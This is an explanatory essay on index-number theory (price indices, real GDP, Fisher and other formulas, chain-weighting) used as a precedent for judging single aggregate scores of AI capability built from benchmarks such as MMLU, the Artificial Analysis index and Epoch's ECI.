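# Price indices and GDP as precedents for a single measure of AI capability

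## What problem do price indices, GDP and AI capability scores share?

A price index is a number that summarises how a large set of prices has changed between two dates. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the money value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Both are aggregates that combine goods and services with no natural unit in common, such as bread, haircuts and computers, into one figure. Organisations that test artificial intelligence now publish aggregates too. These combine the results of many tests into one score for how capable an AI model is in general, although the areas tested, such as coding, physics and office work, also share no natural unit.

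### Bread and phones

Suppose a shop sold 1,000 loaves at $3 and 10 phones at $500 last year, and 1,300 loaves at $4 and 8 phones at $450 this year. Did it sell more this year? The number of items sold rose 30%, from 1,010 to 1,308, but that counts a loaf and a phone equally. Revenue rose 10%, from $8,000 to $8,800, but part of that increase came from the higher price of bread.

Economists work around this by valuing both years' sales at the same prices. At last year's prices, this year's sales come to $7,900, down from $8,000 the year before. At this year's prices, last year's sales come to $8,500, and this year's are 3.5% higher. The quantities of bread and phones are the same in both calculations, but even the direction of the change depends on which year's prices one uses. Economists have formulas for settling on a figure between the two, but bread and phones still have no underlying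 unit in common.

GDP raises the same question for a whole country. Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, so it rises when the country produces more and also when prices rise. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Statisticians calculate it by dividing nominal GDP by a price index, called a deflator. For the shop, the index could track the cost of last year's basket, the list of goods sold and their quantities. That basket cost $8,000 last year and costs $8,500 now, so if the index was 100 last year, it is now 106.25. Dividing this year's takings by 1.0625 gives about $8,280, a rise of 3.5% as before.

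Price indices and measures of real output are what economists call index numbers, which summarise the change in many prices or quantities between two situations. For example, if bread made up 37.5% of last year's spending and phones the other 62.5%, and bread prices have since risen by a third while phone prices have fallen by a tenth, the price index has risen by only 6.25%. The spending shares are the weights, which determine how much each item counts in the aggregate.

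The choice of 100 as an index's starting value is a convention. *Rebasing*, a technical guide to price indices, explains that the base period provides a fixed point of reference, and that statisticians can in most cases move it without recomputing the whole series. The more serious question is what the index measures, and for consumer prices it has an answer. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a paper by Cage and colleagues from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes consumer inflation as the ratio between the least that people must spend in each of two periods to reach the same standard of living. Nobody can measure a standard of living directly, but the cost of keeping it constant is an amount in dollars.

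### Tests that run out

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which people score AI models, often by the share of correct answers. One of the best known is MMLU, released in 2020, which has questions on subjects ranging from history to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and the leading models are now so close to that limit that the differences between them could be noise. A benchmark is saturated when, as here, leading models score too high for it to separate them.

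AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores, and researchers introduced harder tests. One was Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, on which the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 13.4%. That score can't be compared directly with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, because Humanity's Last Exam is much harder and the two scores don't show by how much. As Lee points out, there is no obvious way to compare scores across benchmarks. This is a harder version of the shop's problem, because the shop sold some bread and some phones in both years, whereas an old model and a new one may have no test in common.

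This problem also comes up often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark results, and has had to keep changing what goes into it. When the firm replaced several tests in January 2026, VentureBeat reported, the top models' scores fell from 73 on the old version to 50 or below on the new one, although no model had got worse. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped one test because of saturation and gave the largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work. In September it retired a science test that models had mastered. By October it had also removed GDPval-AA and two other tests, in what it called its biggest upgrade since January.

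The headline score on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard is badly misleading as a record of progress. A blogger who writes as datamager wanted to know how much smarter the best model had become since January 2025, and found that the top score had fallen from 69 to 61 while OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. The index works well enough for its main purpose, comparing the models currently on sale. In October, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time, meant to follow capability "on one continuous scale".

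### What kind of number is a score?

A scale can be continuous and still not show how far apart two things are. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the runners' order but not the gaps between them. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts. The warming from 1°C to 2°C equals that from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because zero is only the point where water freezes. Weight in kilograms forms a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so a four-kilo bag of flour is twice as heavy as a two-kilo one.

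Common claims about AI require each of these scales. "This model is better than that one" requires only an order. "Progress has sped up" compares the size of one step with the size of another, so it requires an interval scale, and "ten times as capable" requires a ratio scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. This means that capability grew almost twice as fast only if a point represents the same amount of capability at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

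Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability meets that condition. A percentage is a ratio scale for questions answered, but not for the ability behind the answers. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call the first person 50% better.

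The same difficulty affects sudden jumps in scores. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematical problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them. That might reflect a broad advance in mathematical skill, or the 60 problems might be so similar that one new trick solved them all. The score rises by the same amount either way, so one has to look at the problems to find out which happened.

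GDP does not fully meet this standard either. Real GDP has the form of a ratio scale, since it has a true zero and a country's output can double. But as the shop example showed, the choice of prices can determine whether measured output rises or falls, so a growth rate has a definite meaning only together with the prices used to calculate it. Economists can say which prices they used and where those prices came from, which is harder to do with a set of benchmark scores.

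### The argument from precedent

People want a single number for AI capability mostly because they want to forecast. A forecast needs a trend to extrapolate, and a benchmark that lasts two years gives a very short one. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one, since both score 0%, or a good model from an extremely good one, since both score 100%, and models improve so fast that they spend little time in between.

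*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) stitches benchmarks together, using models tested on several benchmarks to place models tested on different ones on a single scale. The paper underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's own score for general capability. It uses the longer series this produces to make simple forecasts and to look for the kind of rapid acceleration that might follow if AI systems took over AI research. In simulated data, Epoch could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months, which would be a valuable warning if the method worked as well on real models. Epoch concedes that one number per model is "over-simplified".

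Price indices, real GDP and AI capability scores all combine different things that have no natural unit in common. Epoch AI itself calls an ECI value, taken alone, "an abstract number". If the lack of a unit made a capability score meaningless, it would make real GDP meaningless too, since loaves and phones share no natural unit either. Yet finance ministries build their budgets on forecasts of real GDP, and central banks consider price indices when they set interest rates, so an aggregate can evidently be useful without a natural unit.

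This argument seems right, but it answers only the objection that a number must be worthless if the things it combines have no common unit. It gives no reason to trust a capability index as much as people trust GDP. To justify that trust, one would have to know what makes GDP useful and then check whether benchmark scores have the same properties.

The weights in a price index come from a great many decisions by customers about what to buy. If a loaf costs $3 and a phone costs $500, one phone costs as much as 167 loaves, and customers who know both prices take them into account. Nobody trades points on one AI benchmark for points on another, so an editor has to choose the weights. In its current index, Artificial Analysis gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, and splits coding's 25% into 15% for one benchmark and 10% for another. These choices are sensible,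 but another editor could choose differently, and no market exists that would show either editor to be wrong.

Defenders of a single score have no prices to use as weights, but they can point out that benchmarks tend to agree. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. Even between benchmarks from different categories, the median was 0.68. If benchmarks rank models similarly, the choice of weights matters less than it does for a price index when bread gets more expensive and phones get cheaper.

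But a rank correlation measures only order, and the forecaster wants to know about distances. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services on top of a capability score, warns that "agreement on rankings does not license claims about levels or increments". Vaintrob also doubts that the agreement is as impressive as it looks, because benchmarks are not very independent of one another. Twenty that show the same trend might amount to roughly three pieces of evidence.

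### Who makes the comparison

Few writers have compared GDP and AI capability scores at length. More often, people discussing AI scores borrow terms from economic statistics. When Epoch AI announced its index online, one reader asked how it planned to "re-base" the index over time. Epoch replied that it had set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150, and that it would try to keep those two scores fixed as it added new benchmarks.

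In price statistics, rebasing does mean choosing which point in the series equals 100. But the reader was worried about how the index would continue once its present benchmarks saturate, which a price statistician would call a change of basket. The two are easy to confuse, but changing the basket is much harder. Rebasing a price index changes the level of the whole series but not its growth rates, whereas replacing the goods in the basket can change the growth rates too.

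Lewis mentions in passing that economic indicators have "index number problems" of their own, but still judges them "perhaps the least-bad summary" of where AI stands, because people know why they should care if unemployment doubles but not whether they should care if the ECI reaches 300. This is an argument for using economic data instead of capability scores, so it doesn't support the scores. Vaintrob likewise suggests looking at what people will pay for AI. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the possibility of linking the two kinds of measure, since an extra ECI point at the frontier might translate into revenue.

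Some AI researchers hope to use money to give their scores a meaning, while some economists want to use those same scores to work out what the money buys. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) discusses estimates that AI output, adjusted for quality, grows by more than 2000% a year, far faster than the spending counted in GDP. That adjustment requires a measure of quality, and according to *The Price of Intelligence*, Makridis and Brynjolfsson proposed in 2026 that experimental price indices for software should use benchmark scores.

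## How do economists combine unlike goods, and what justifies the formula?

As the shop's sales of bread and phones showed, measured growth depends on which year's prices one uses. Economists have proposed many formulas for dealing with this. They agree on the arithmetic but have argued for well over a century about what would make one formula right and another wrong.

### One household, six formulas

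A household buys only bread and phones. Last year it bought 100 loaves at $2 each and one phone at $200, for a total of $400. This year a loaf costs $3 and a phone costs $100, and the household buys 90 loaves and three phones for $570. How much of this 42.5% rise in spending is a change in prices, and how much is a change in what the household got?

The Laspeyres price index, which dates from 1871, compares the cost of last year's basket at last year's prices and at this year's. That basket cost $400 last year and still costs $400, because bread's higher price and the phone's lower price cancel out. The index is 1.00, so by this measure there has been no inflation and all of the 42.5% nominal growth is real. The Paasche price index, from 1874, uses this year's basket instead. That basket costs $570 now and would have cost $780 at last year's prices, so the index is 0.73. By this measure,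 prices have fallen 27% and real growth is 95%.

The table adds four more formulas, where p is a price, q a quantity and s a good's share of spending, with 0 for last year and 1 for this year. Σ means adding over all the goods, Π means multiplying over them, and n is the number of goods. Real growth is the rise in spending after dividing by the price index.

| Formula | Definition | Price index | Real growth |
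|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ | 400 / 400 = 1.00 | 42.5% |
| Paasche | Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁ | 570 / 780 = 0.73 | 95% |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | 0.855 | 66.7% |
| Walsh | Σp₁√(q₀q₁) / Σp₀√(q₀q₁) | 458 / 536 = 0.854 | 66.9% |
| Törnqvist | Π(p₁/p₀) to the power (s₀+s₁)/2 | 1.5^0.487 × 0.5^0.513 = 0.854 | 66.9% |
| Jevons | Π(p₁/p₀) to the power 1/n | √(1.5 × 0.5) = 0.866 | 64.5% |

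The gap between 42.5% and 95% comes from substitution, or buying more of whatever has become relatively cheaper. A phone cost as much as 100 loaves last year but only 33 this year, so the household bought two more phones and ten fewer loaves. At last year's prices, the extra phones add $400 and the missing loaves subtract $20, so the $400 basket has grown by $380, or 95%. At this year's prices, the phones add only $200 and the loaves subtract $30. The old basket also costs $400 at this year's prices, so the growth is $170, or 42.5%.

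If the household had bought 50% more of both goods, the Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher formulas would all have given real growth of exactly 50%. The formulas disagree only when both relative prices and the mix of purchases change. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a chapter of the international rulebook for calculating GDP, explains that the Laspeyres index is higher than the Paasche index whenever prices and quantities tend to move in opposite directions. This is the normal pattern for buyers, but producers who can choose what to make shift towards goods whose prices have risen, so for them the Paasche index is higher.

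Choosing between the rows of the table requires a further justification. The current international manual, the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), is the joint work of six organisations, including Eurostat and the World Bank. In *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, a draft chapter for that manual, Diewert (2021) sorts the justifications into four approaches, based on fixed baskets, tests that a good formula should pass, statistics, and the economics of how people choose.

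### Pricing the same basket twice

The oldest approach is to price a fixed list of goods at different dates. Massachusetts set its soldiers' pay this way in 1780, one of the early cases in Diewert's *The Early History of Price Index Research* (2013). Because the list doesn't change, any change in its cost must be due to prices, and a soldier could check the sum himself.

There are two natural baskets to price. *The Ottawa Group After 30 Years*, a paper on an international working group of price statisticians, describes the Laspeyres and Paasche formulas as equally plausible and suggests an evenly weighted average of the two if one needs a single figure. Fisher's formula averages the two indices, while Walsh's averages the quantities of each good in the two baskets and then prices the averaged basket in both years. For the household, that basket holds about 95 loaves and 1.7 phones.

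Fisher's square root takes the geometric mean of 1.00 and 0.73, rather than their ordinary mean of 0.865, because ordinary means can show a price rise when prices end where they began. Suppose next year's prices and purchases go back exactly to last year's. The Laspeyres index for that change is 1.37 and the Paasche index is 1.00, so their ordinary mean is 1.185. Multiplying 0.865 by 1.185 gives 1.025, a rise of 2.5%, although every price is back at its starting level. The geometric means for the two changes multiply to exactly 1, which correctly shows no overall change.

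This is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean, but it is based on a property that any sensible index should have, not on baskets.

### Tests that a formula should pass

The American economist Irving Fisher based the choice of formula entirely on such properties. Cruz e Silva and Almeida (2020), in *The making of index numbers in the early 1920s*, trace his campaign to a meeting of the American Statistical Association in December 1920, where he defended what he called the ideal formula. Francis Edgeworth had opposed the idea of a single best formula, but Fisher wanted one that would serve every purpose. Fisher published his book *The Making of Index Numbers* in 1922.

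Two of Fisher's tests are still in everyday use. The time reversal test requires an index from last year to this year to be the reciprocal of the index from this year to last. The Laspeyres formula fails this test because, in the example, it gives no change in prices going forward and a 37% rise going backward. The factor reversal test requires a price index multiplied by the quantity index of the same form to equal the change in spending. Laspeyres fails this test too, since its price index of 1.00 times its quantity index of 1.95 is 1.95, while spending rose by a factor of only 1.425. Fisher's formula passes both tests.

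It also passes many other tests. Diewert (2020) concludes that it seems to satisfy a larger number of reasonable tests than any other formula for comparing two periods. This counts in its favour, but the number of tests a formula passes depends on who drew up the list, and some of the tests on any long list conflict with each other.

The bread and phones example can easily show the conflict. If no price has changed, a price index should be 1, whatever people bought. If no quantity has changed, the index should equal the change in spending, because only prices can have caused that change. And if prices and quantities change in several steps, the indices for the steps should multiply to give the index for the whole change. Economists call this last requirement circularity.

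Now imagine that the household had bought last year's basket in both years. Its spending would have stayed at $400, so the price index has to be 1.00. But there is also a roundabout route between the same two situations:

1. The household switches to the basket of 90 loaves and three phones while prices stay as they were. No price has changed, so the index for this step is 1.
2. Prices change and the basket doesn't. Spending falls from $780 to $570, so the index is 0.73.
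3. The household switches back to 100 loaves and one phone at the new prices. Again no price has changed, and the index is 1.

The steps multiply to 0.73, while the direct comparison gave 1.00. No formula, however clever, can satisfy all three requirements.

Mathematical economists proved broader results of this kind. Swamy (1965), in *Consistency of Fisher's Tests*, showed that index-number theory had no consistent set of tests for choosing a formula, and that at least two of the standard tests conflict with the requirements of economic theory. Eichhorn (1976), in *Fisher's Tests Revisited*, found that no formula satisfies all of Fisher's tests even when they are weakened considerably, but that if any one of the weakened tests is dropped, some formula satisfies the rest. Whoever chooses a formula therefore has to decide which test to give up.

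Users of Fisher's formula give up circularity, which matters a lot when they multiply many years together. Others prefer to keep it, including the economist Christopher O'Donnell, who has proposed a rival family of what he calls proper indexes, also on the basis of tests. In *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, Diewert (2026) grants that one of O'Donnell's practical formulas becomes useful after a modification and that another is useful under certain conditions. A century after Fisher, economists have used the tests to rule out many bad formulas, but they have not agreed on a best one. Passing the tests also does not establish what a formula measures.

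### A common trend with noise around it

A statistician might say that a price index measures the trend common to all prices. If a country prints a lot of money, all its prices tend to rise together, but each price also moves because of more particular causes, such as a bad harvest or a new factory. We can write the change in the logarithm of each price as the common trend plus a random disturbance. Averaging these changes over many goods cancels most of the disturbances and leaves the trend.

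A plain average of the logarithms gives the Jevons index, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. Averaging logarithms works better than averaging the price changes directly because the index returns to its starting value when prices do. If bread rises by half and phones fall by half, the direct average shows no change. If both prices then return to their original levels, bread falls by a third and phones double, and the direct average shows a 33% rise. The Jevons index is 0.866 for the first change and 1.155 for the second, which multiply to 1.

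But the Jevons index gives every good the same weight, so a change in the price of matches matters as much as a change in rents. An obvious remedy is to weight goods by spending. If we repeatedly pick a dollar of the household's spending at random, half the time from last year and half from this year, and record the change in the logarithm of the price of what it bought, the average change is the logarithm of the Törnqvist index. Diewert therefore finds that the statistical approach favours Törnqvist.

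The weakness of this approach is that it assumes a common trend, which the example lacks. The price of bread rose 50% and the price of phones fell 50%, so it is odd to call a 15% fall the true movement of prices and treat both actual movements as errors around it. Phones may have become cheaper because firms learned to make them better, and observing more goods won't average that out. The disturbances aren't independent either, since a bad wheat harvest raises the prices of bread, pasta and beer at once. The approach makes most sense for near-identical items, such as the same loaf in forty shops.

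### What the same life would cost

The economic approach starts from what people want. Cage and colleagues define consumer inflation as the ratio between the least that people must spend in each of two periods to reach the same standard of living, a definition that goes back to the Russian economist A. A. Konüs in 1924. Calculating this ratio requires assuming that a household has settled preferences between baskets of goods and never pays more than it must for the standard of living it gets.

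Nobody can observe preferences directly, but Konüs showed how to bound the change in the cost of living without observing them. At this year's prices, the household could reach last year's standard of living by buying last year's basket again for $400. It might spend less by buying fewer loaves and more phones, but it can't need more than $400. It also spent $400 last year, so the cost of last year's standard of living has changed by a factor of at most 400/400 = 1.00, which is the Laspeyres index.

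This year's standard of living costs the household $570 at this year's prices. At last year's prices, the household could have reached that standard by buying this year's basket for $780, and perhaps by buying a different basket for less. The cost of that standard has therefore changed by a factor of at least 570/780, or about 0.73, which is the Paasche index.

Laspeyres gives a ceiling for the cost of living at last year's standard of living, while Paasche gives a floor for the cost at this year's standard. Konüs also proved that for some standard of living in between, the true index lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche figures. When the two figures are close together, any average of them must therefore be near the true index for that standard. Diewert regards this as a fairly strong justification for the Fisher index in such cases.

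The starting assumptions can be doubted, because real households are inconsistent and stock up during sales, so what they buy in a week isn't what they consume in it. Because of this stockpiling, Diewert thinks cost-of-living indices for single households may be more or less meaningless from one day to the next, and he prefers periods of a month or a quarter. He offers a modest defence of the consistency assumption, which is that people do buy more of a thing when its price drops a lot, and the theory formalises that habit.

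### One answer for every standard of living

A more awkward problem is that there may be no single cost of living. If a poor household lives on 100 loaves and has no phone, and its basket cost $200 last year and costs $300 now, its cost of living has risen 50%. A rich household with 100 loaves and ten phones, whose basket cost $2,200 last year and costs $1,300 now, has seen a fall of 41%. Both households face the same prices, and they may even have the same tastes, in that the poor one would buy phones too if it had the money.

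One index can hold at every standard of living only if preferences are homothetic, meaning that how people divide their budget depends on relative prices and not on how rich they are. With such preferences, a household that spends half its money on bread would still spend half on bread if its income rose tenfold.

The algebra is short. Write C(u, p) for the least that it costs to reach a standard of living u at prices p. If preferences are homothetic, a life twice as good takes exactly twice as much of everything, on a suitable scale for u, so C(u, p) = u × c(p), where c(p) is the cost of one unit of living standard. The cost-of-living index is then

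C(u, p₁) / C(u, p₀) = u c(p₁) / u c(p₀) = c(p₁) / c(p₀),

and u has dropped out. The argument also runs in the other direction. Suppose the index were the same for every u. Then the cost of any standard of living at new prices would be its cost at old prices times a number that depends on prices alone. Cost would again split into one factor for the standard of living and one for prices, and budget shares couldn't depend on income. So nothing weaker than homothetic preferences will do.

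Ronald Shephard saw the importance of this condition in 1953, and *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (Samuelson and Swamy, 1974) developed the theory around it. Under the condition, Konüs's two one-sided limits apply to the same index, which must lie between 0.73 and 1.00. The two figures also provide a check, because if the Paasche figure had been above the Laspeyres one, no cost-minimising household with unchanging homothetic preferences could have bought those two baskets.

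Homothetic preferences also give real growth a meaning. If the true quantity index is 1.67, the household is exactly as well off with this year's purchases as it would be with 1.67 times last year's, or 167 loaves and 1.67 phones. (Fractions of a phone make sense as an average over many such households.) In this sense, "67% more" is a ratio-scale statement, but it doesn't mean 67% more happiness. Trammell (2026) likewise warns in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that doubling every quantity need not double utility in any meaningful sense.

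The condition is false, since rich people spend a smaller share of their income on food than poor people do. Trammell points out that a single measure of real consumption for a whole economy also requires people to share the same preferences, which they don't, and he bases a serious criticism of GDP on these failures. Diewert accepts that the evidence contradicts the assumption, but considers it a tolerable approximation within narrow groups of goods. For example, it is more plausible that rich and poor people divide their spending on bread between white and brown in the same way than that they divide their whole income in the same way.

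### How a formula can be exactly right

Even with homothetic preferences, a range from 0.73 to 1.00 is wide. To narrow it one has to say something about the shape of preferences. Suppose that the household's standard of living from b loaves and h phones is

f(b, h) = √(b² + 5,400bh + 10,000h²).

The formula fits the example perfectly, though it looks arbitrary. If a household with these preferences has 100 loaves and one phone, a bit more phone is worth 100 times as much to it as a bit more bread, and last year a phone cost 100 times as much as a loaf. With 90 loaves and three phones, the ratio is 33, which matches this year's price ratio. So in both years the household bought what best suited its preferences for the money it spent.

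Now that we know the household's preferences, we can calculate its true cost of living. At this year's prices, the household could match last year's standard of living with 54 loaves and 1.8 phones, for $342 instead of $400. The true index is 342/400, or 0.855. Fisher's formula gives exactly the same figure without using 5,400 or 10,000.

The reason is a cancellation. Multiply out the standard-of-living formula for two different baskets at once, and define

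M(q₀, q₁) = b₀b₁ + 2,700(b₀h₁ + b₁h₀) + 10,000h₀h₁.

When both baskets are the same, M is just f squared. A household that spends its money well buys each good up to the point where its price is proportional to what a little more of it would add to the standard of living. With this kind of preferences, it follows that:

- the Laspeyres quantity index is M(q₀, q₁) / f(q₀)², or 1,092,000 / 560,000 = 1.95;
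- the Paasche quantity index is f(q₁)² / M(q₀, q₁), or 1,556,100 / 1,092,000 = 1.425.

Each fraction contains M(q₀, q₁), which a statistician can't know from prices and quantities alone. It is in the numerator of one fraction and the denominator of the other, so multiplying the two cancels it and leaves f(q₁)² / f(q₀)². The square root of that is the true change in the standard of living, and it is also Fisher's quantity index.

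The same result holds for any number of goods and any symmetric set of coefficients, provided the preferences make economic sense near the baskets people actually bought. With 1,000 goods there would be 500,500 coefficients, and Fisher's formula makes it unnecessary to estimate any of them. Economists call a formula exact for a kind of preferences when it reproduces the true index for them.

Being exact for some preferences is a weak test, since even the Laspeyres index is exact for people who never substitute one good for another. *Exact and superlative index numbers* (Diewert, 1976) calls a formula superlative if it is exact for a flexible description of preferences. A flexible description has enough free coefficients to match any smooth homothetic preferences near a given point, including how readily people swap one good for another. The Fisher, Walsh and Törnqvist formulas are all superlative.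 Törnqvist's can also be exact when preferences aren't homothetic. It then measures the change in the cost of a standard of living midway between the two years' standards, though the index for other standards of living may be quite different.

There are infinitely many superlative formulas, but they mostly give similar results. Diewert shows that they approximate one another closely when prices and quantities change little between the two periods, whereas Laspeyres and Paasche approximate them less closely. Even in the example, where prices moved by half and phone purchases tripled, Fisher, Walsh and Törnqvist are within about 0.1 percent of each other.

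The superlative formulas agree so closely because they all assume similarly smooth preferences, so their results aren't three independent measurements of the true index. Smooth preferences are a sensible guess, but the household's purchases alone show only that the index lies between 0.73 and 1.00. Other homothetic preferences, with sharper corners than the ones above, would lead a household to the same two baskets and could put the index anywhere in that range. Diewert also warns that statisticians generally don't know over what range of prices the assumed preferences behave properly, so large price changes can leave a formula inexact.

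The other approaches lead to the same few formulas, so people who disagree about what a price index is for can still agree on what to calculate. This agreement is some justification for the formulas. Averaging baskets favours Fisher and Walsh, the tests favour Fisher and Törnqvist, the statistical view favours Törnqvist, and the economic theory supports all three.

### What statistical offices actually do

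Most published consumer price indices don't use any of these three formulas throughout, because statistical offices are limited by what data they have and when they get it. The IMF's *Calculating CPIs in Practice* describes a two-step calculation in which statisticians compute an index for each narrow group of products, then average those indices to build the overall one.

Within a narrow product group, economists often have only prices. A price collector can see what a loaf costs but not how many loaves the shop sold. Diewert (2021), in the manual's draft chapter on indices for such groups, calls such an index "a more primitive concept that relies on price data only". The unweighted Jevons formula is suitable here when the products are similar enough for equal weights to cause little error.

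At the higher level, statistical offices have weights, but they are old. Surveys of what households bought take a long time to process, and an office has to publish inflation within weeks. So it takes the quantities from an earlier survey year and prices that basket in both of the periods it wants to compare. This is the Lowe index, Σp₁q_b / Σp₀q_b, where b is the survey year. The office can't compute a Fisher index on time because it doesn't yet have this year's quantities.

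The international rules for GDP are in the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), which keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition. The United Nations chapter on prices and volumes says that the various theoretical approaches all support Fisher, and that the gap between superlative indices and Laspeyres or Paasche is due to substitution. It recommends updating the weights every year and linking the years together, but doesn't require Fisher, noting that Laspeyres indices need no current weights, come out sooner and are easier to understand. It also suggests checking later, when all the data are in, how much difference a superlative formula would have made. The same chapter discourages the phrase "at constant prices", because a Fisher or Törnqvist volume series doesn't use the prices of any one period.

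### Keynes and the two queens

John Maynard Keynes thought economists were wrong to build exact theories on such numbers. In *The Choice of Units*, chapter 4 of his *General Theory* (1936), he objects that a community's output is a collection of unlike things that nobody can strictly measure, except in special cases such as when two outputs contain every item in the same proportions. He finds the general price level just as vague. He compares saying that output is higher and prices lower than ten years ago to saying that Queen Victoria was "a better queen but not a happier woman than Queen Elizabeth". Such a statement has a meaning and may well be interesting, he writes, but it is "unsuitable as material for the differential calculus", and an exact theory built on it has only "a mock precision".

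Keynes accepted the statistics as approximate comparisons that rest on judgement, and thought them fine for historical description. He objected to using them in causal theory, where he considered them both vague and unnecessary. A factory owner deciding how many people to hire compares wages with expected takings, both in money, and doesn't need to know the nation's total output. Keynes therefore proposed to work with just two units, money and hours of labour.

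Hours of labour aren't all alike either. Keynes dealt with this by counting an hour paid at double the ordinary wage as two hours, which makes his total an index number with wages as the weights. He says this causes no difficulty unless relative wages are very unstable. The same is true of bread and phones. If a phone had cost 100 loaves in both years, the Laspeyres and Paasche formulas would have agreed. Keynes had found a total whose relative prices he expected to stay stable. That is reasonable over a few years, but it doesn't solve the problem of adding unlike things.

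The better reply to Keynes is that vagueness comes in degrees, and we can often say how much of it there is. Konüs had put limits on the cost of living twelve years before the *General Theory*, although his paper appeared in English only in 1939, whereas nobody can put limits on how much happier one of Keynes's queens was than the other. If the Laspeyres and Paasche figures for real growth are 2.9% and 3.1%, a theorist who uses 3% is hardly guilty of mock precision, at least in the choice of formula. If they are 42.5% and 95%, Keynes is right, and it is a little absurd to quote 66.7% to a decimal place.

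How closely the good formulas agree depends on the comparison. From one year to the next, prices and quantities usually change smoothly and the formulas give nearly the same result. Diewert cautions that they may differ more in comparisons between countries, or in monthly or quarterly figures, which have seasonal swings. Comparisons over decades are harder still, because relative prices and what people buy have had time to change a lot.

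## How is a series continued when the basket keeps changing?

A fixed-base series values every year's output at the prices of a single base year. A chained series compares each year only with the next, using prices from those two years, and multiplies the results together, so comparing 1990 with 2020 takes thirty year-to-year comparisons. The basket can change a little at each link, so the first and last years needn't have any goods in common, as long as each year shares enough goods with its neighbours. The stitching of AI benchmarks relies on the same idea.

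### Potato chips and computers

In *Chain-weighting*, a 1995 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Steindel imagines an economy with two products. Between 1977 and 1992, yearly potato chip production rises from 10,000 bags to 13,000, and the price of a bag rises from $2.00 to $3.50. Computer production doubles every five years, from one machine to eight, while the price halves each time, from $10,000 to $1,250.

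The first chained figure takes three steps:

1. At 1977 prices, output rises from $30,000 in 1977 to $42,000 in 1982, or 40%.
2. At 1982 prices, output rises from $30,000 to $37,500, or 25%.
3. The average of the two is 32.5%. (Fisher's geometric mean gives 32.3%.)

Repeating this calculation for 1982–87 and 1987–92, using the prices at both ends of each period, gives the last column of the table. Multiplying the three links (1.325 × 1.272 × 1.233) gives growth of about 108% over the fifteen years.

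| Period | Growth at 1977 prices | Growth at 1992 prices | Chained growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | 40.0% | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| 1982–87 | 52.4% | 14.6% | 27.2% |
| 1987–92 | 65.6% | 18.1% | 23.3% |
| 1977–92 | 253.3% | 53.1% | 107.8% |

The first column is so high because, at 1977 prices, the eight computers bought in 1992 count as $80,000 of output, although buyers paid only $10,000 for them.

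The two fixed-base columns also show growth speeding up, while the chained column shows it slowing down. With fixed prices, computers make up a growing share of the total, so the total's growth rate approaches that of computers. The chained weights follow actual spending, and computers' share of spending falls from 33% to 18%. Anyone looking for an acceleration in an aggregate, whether GDP or AI capability, therefore has to check that the weights didn't produce it.

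### Why the United States switched in 1996

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, used the prices of a fixed base year until 1996. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated what that method would have shown for 1998. For the same goods and services, growth would have been 4.5% with 1995 prices, 6.5% with 1990 prices, 18.8% with 1980 prices and 37.4% with 1970 prices.

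Most of the difference comes from computers. BEA began adjusting computer prices for quality in the mid-1980s, and the adjusted prices showed enormous falls. An earlier base year therefore gives each unit of computing power more weight. Whelan points out that the computers produced in 1998 would have been worth an enormous amount at 1992 prices, but nobody would have bought that many at those prices. He asks why we should care about the base year's prices at all.

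BEA used to deal with this by moving the base year forward about every five years, which made recent growth figures more sensible but also revised them. According to Steindel, moving the base from 1982 to 1987 cut average growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points a year. By the late 1990s the revisions would have been much larger, as the gap between 4.5% and 6.5% suggests, and predictably downward.

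A recent base year also distorts growth in the distant past, in the opposite direction. Goods whose production grew fastest are cheap at recent prices, so their early growth gets little weight. When BEA extended its revised accounts back to 1929, its estimate of average growth for 1929–58 rose from 2.8% to 3.4% a year, largely because of chaining. Similarly, manufacturing grew 1.7% a year between 1977 and 1987 at fixed 1987 prices, but 2.7% with chaining (San Francisco Fed, 2002).

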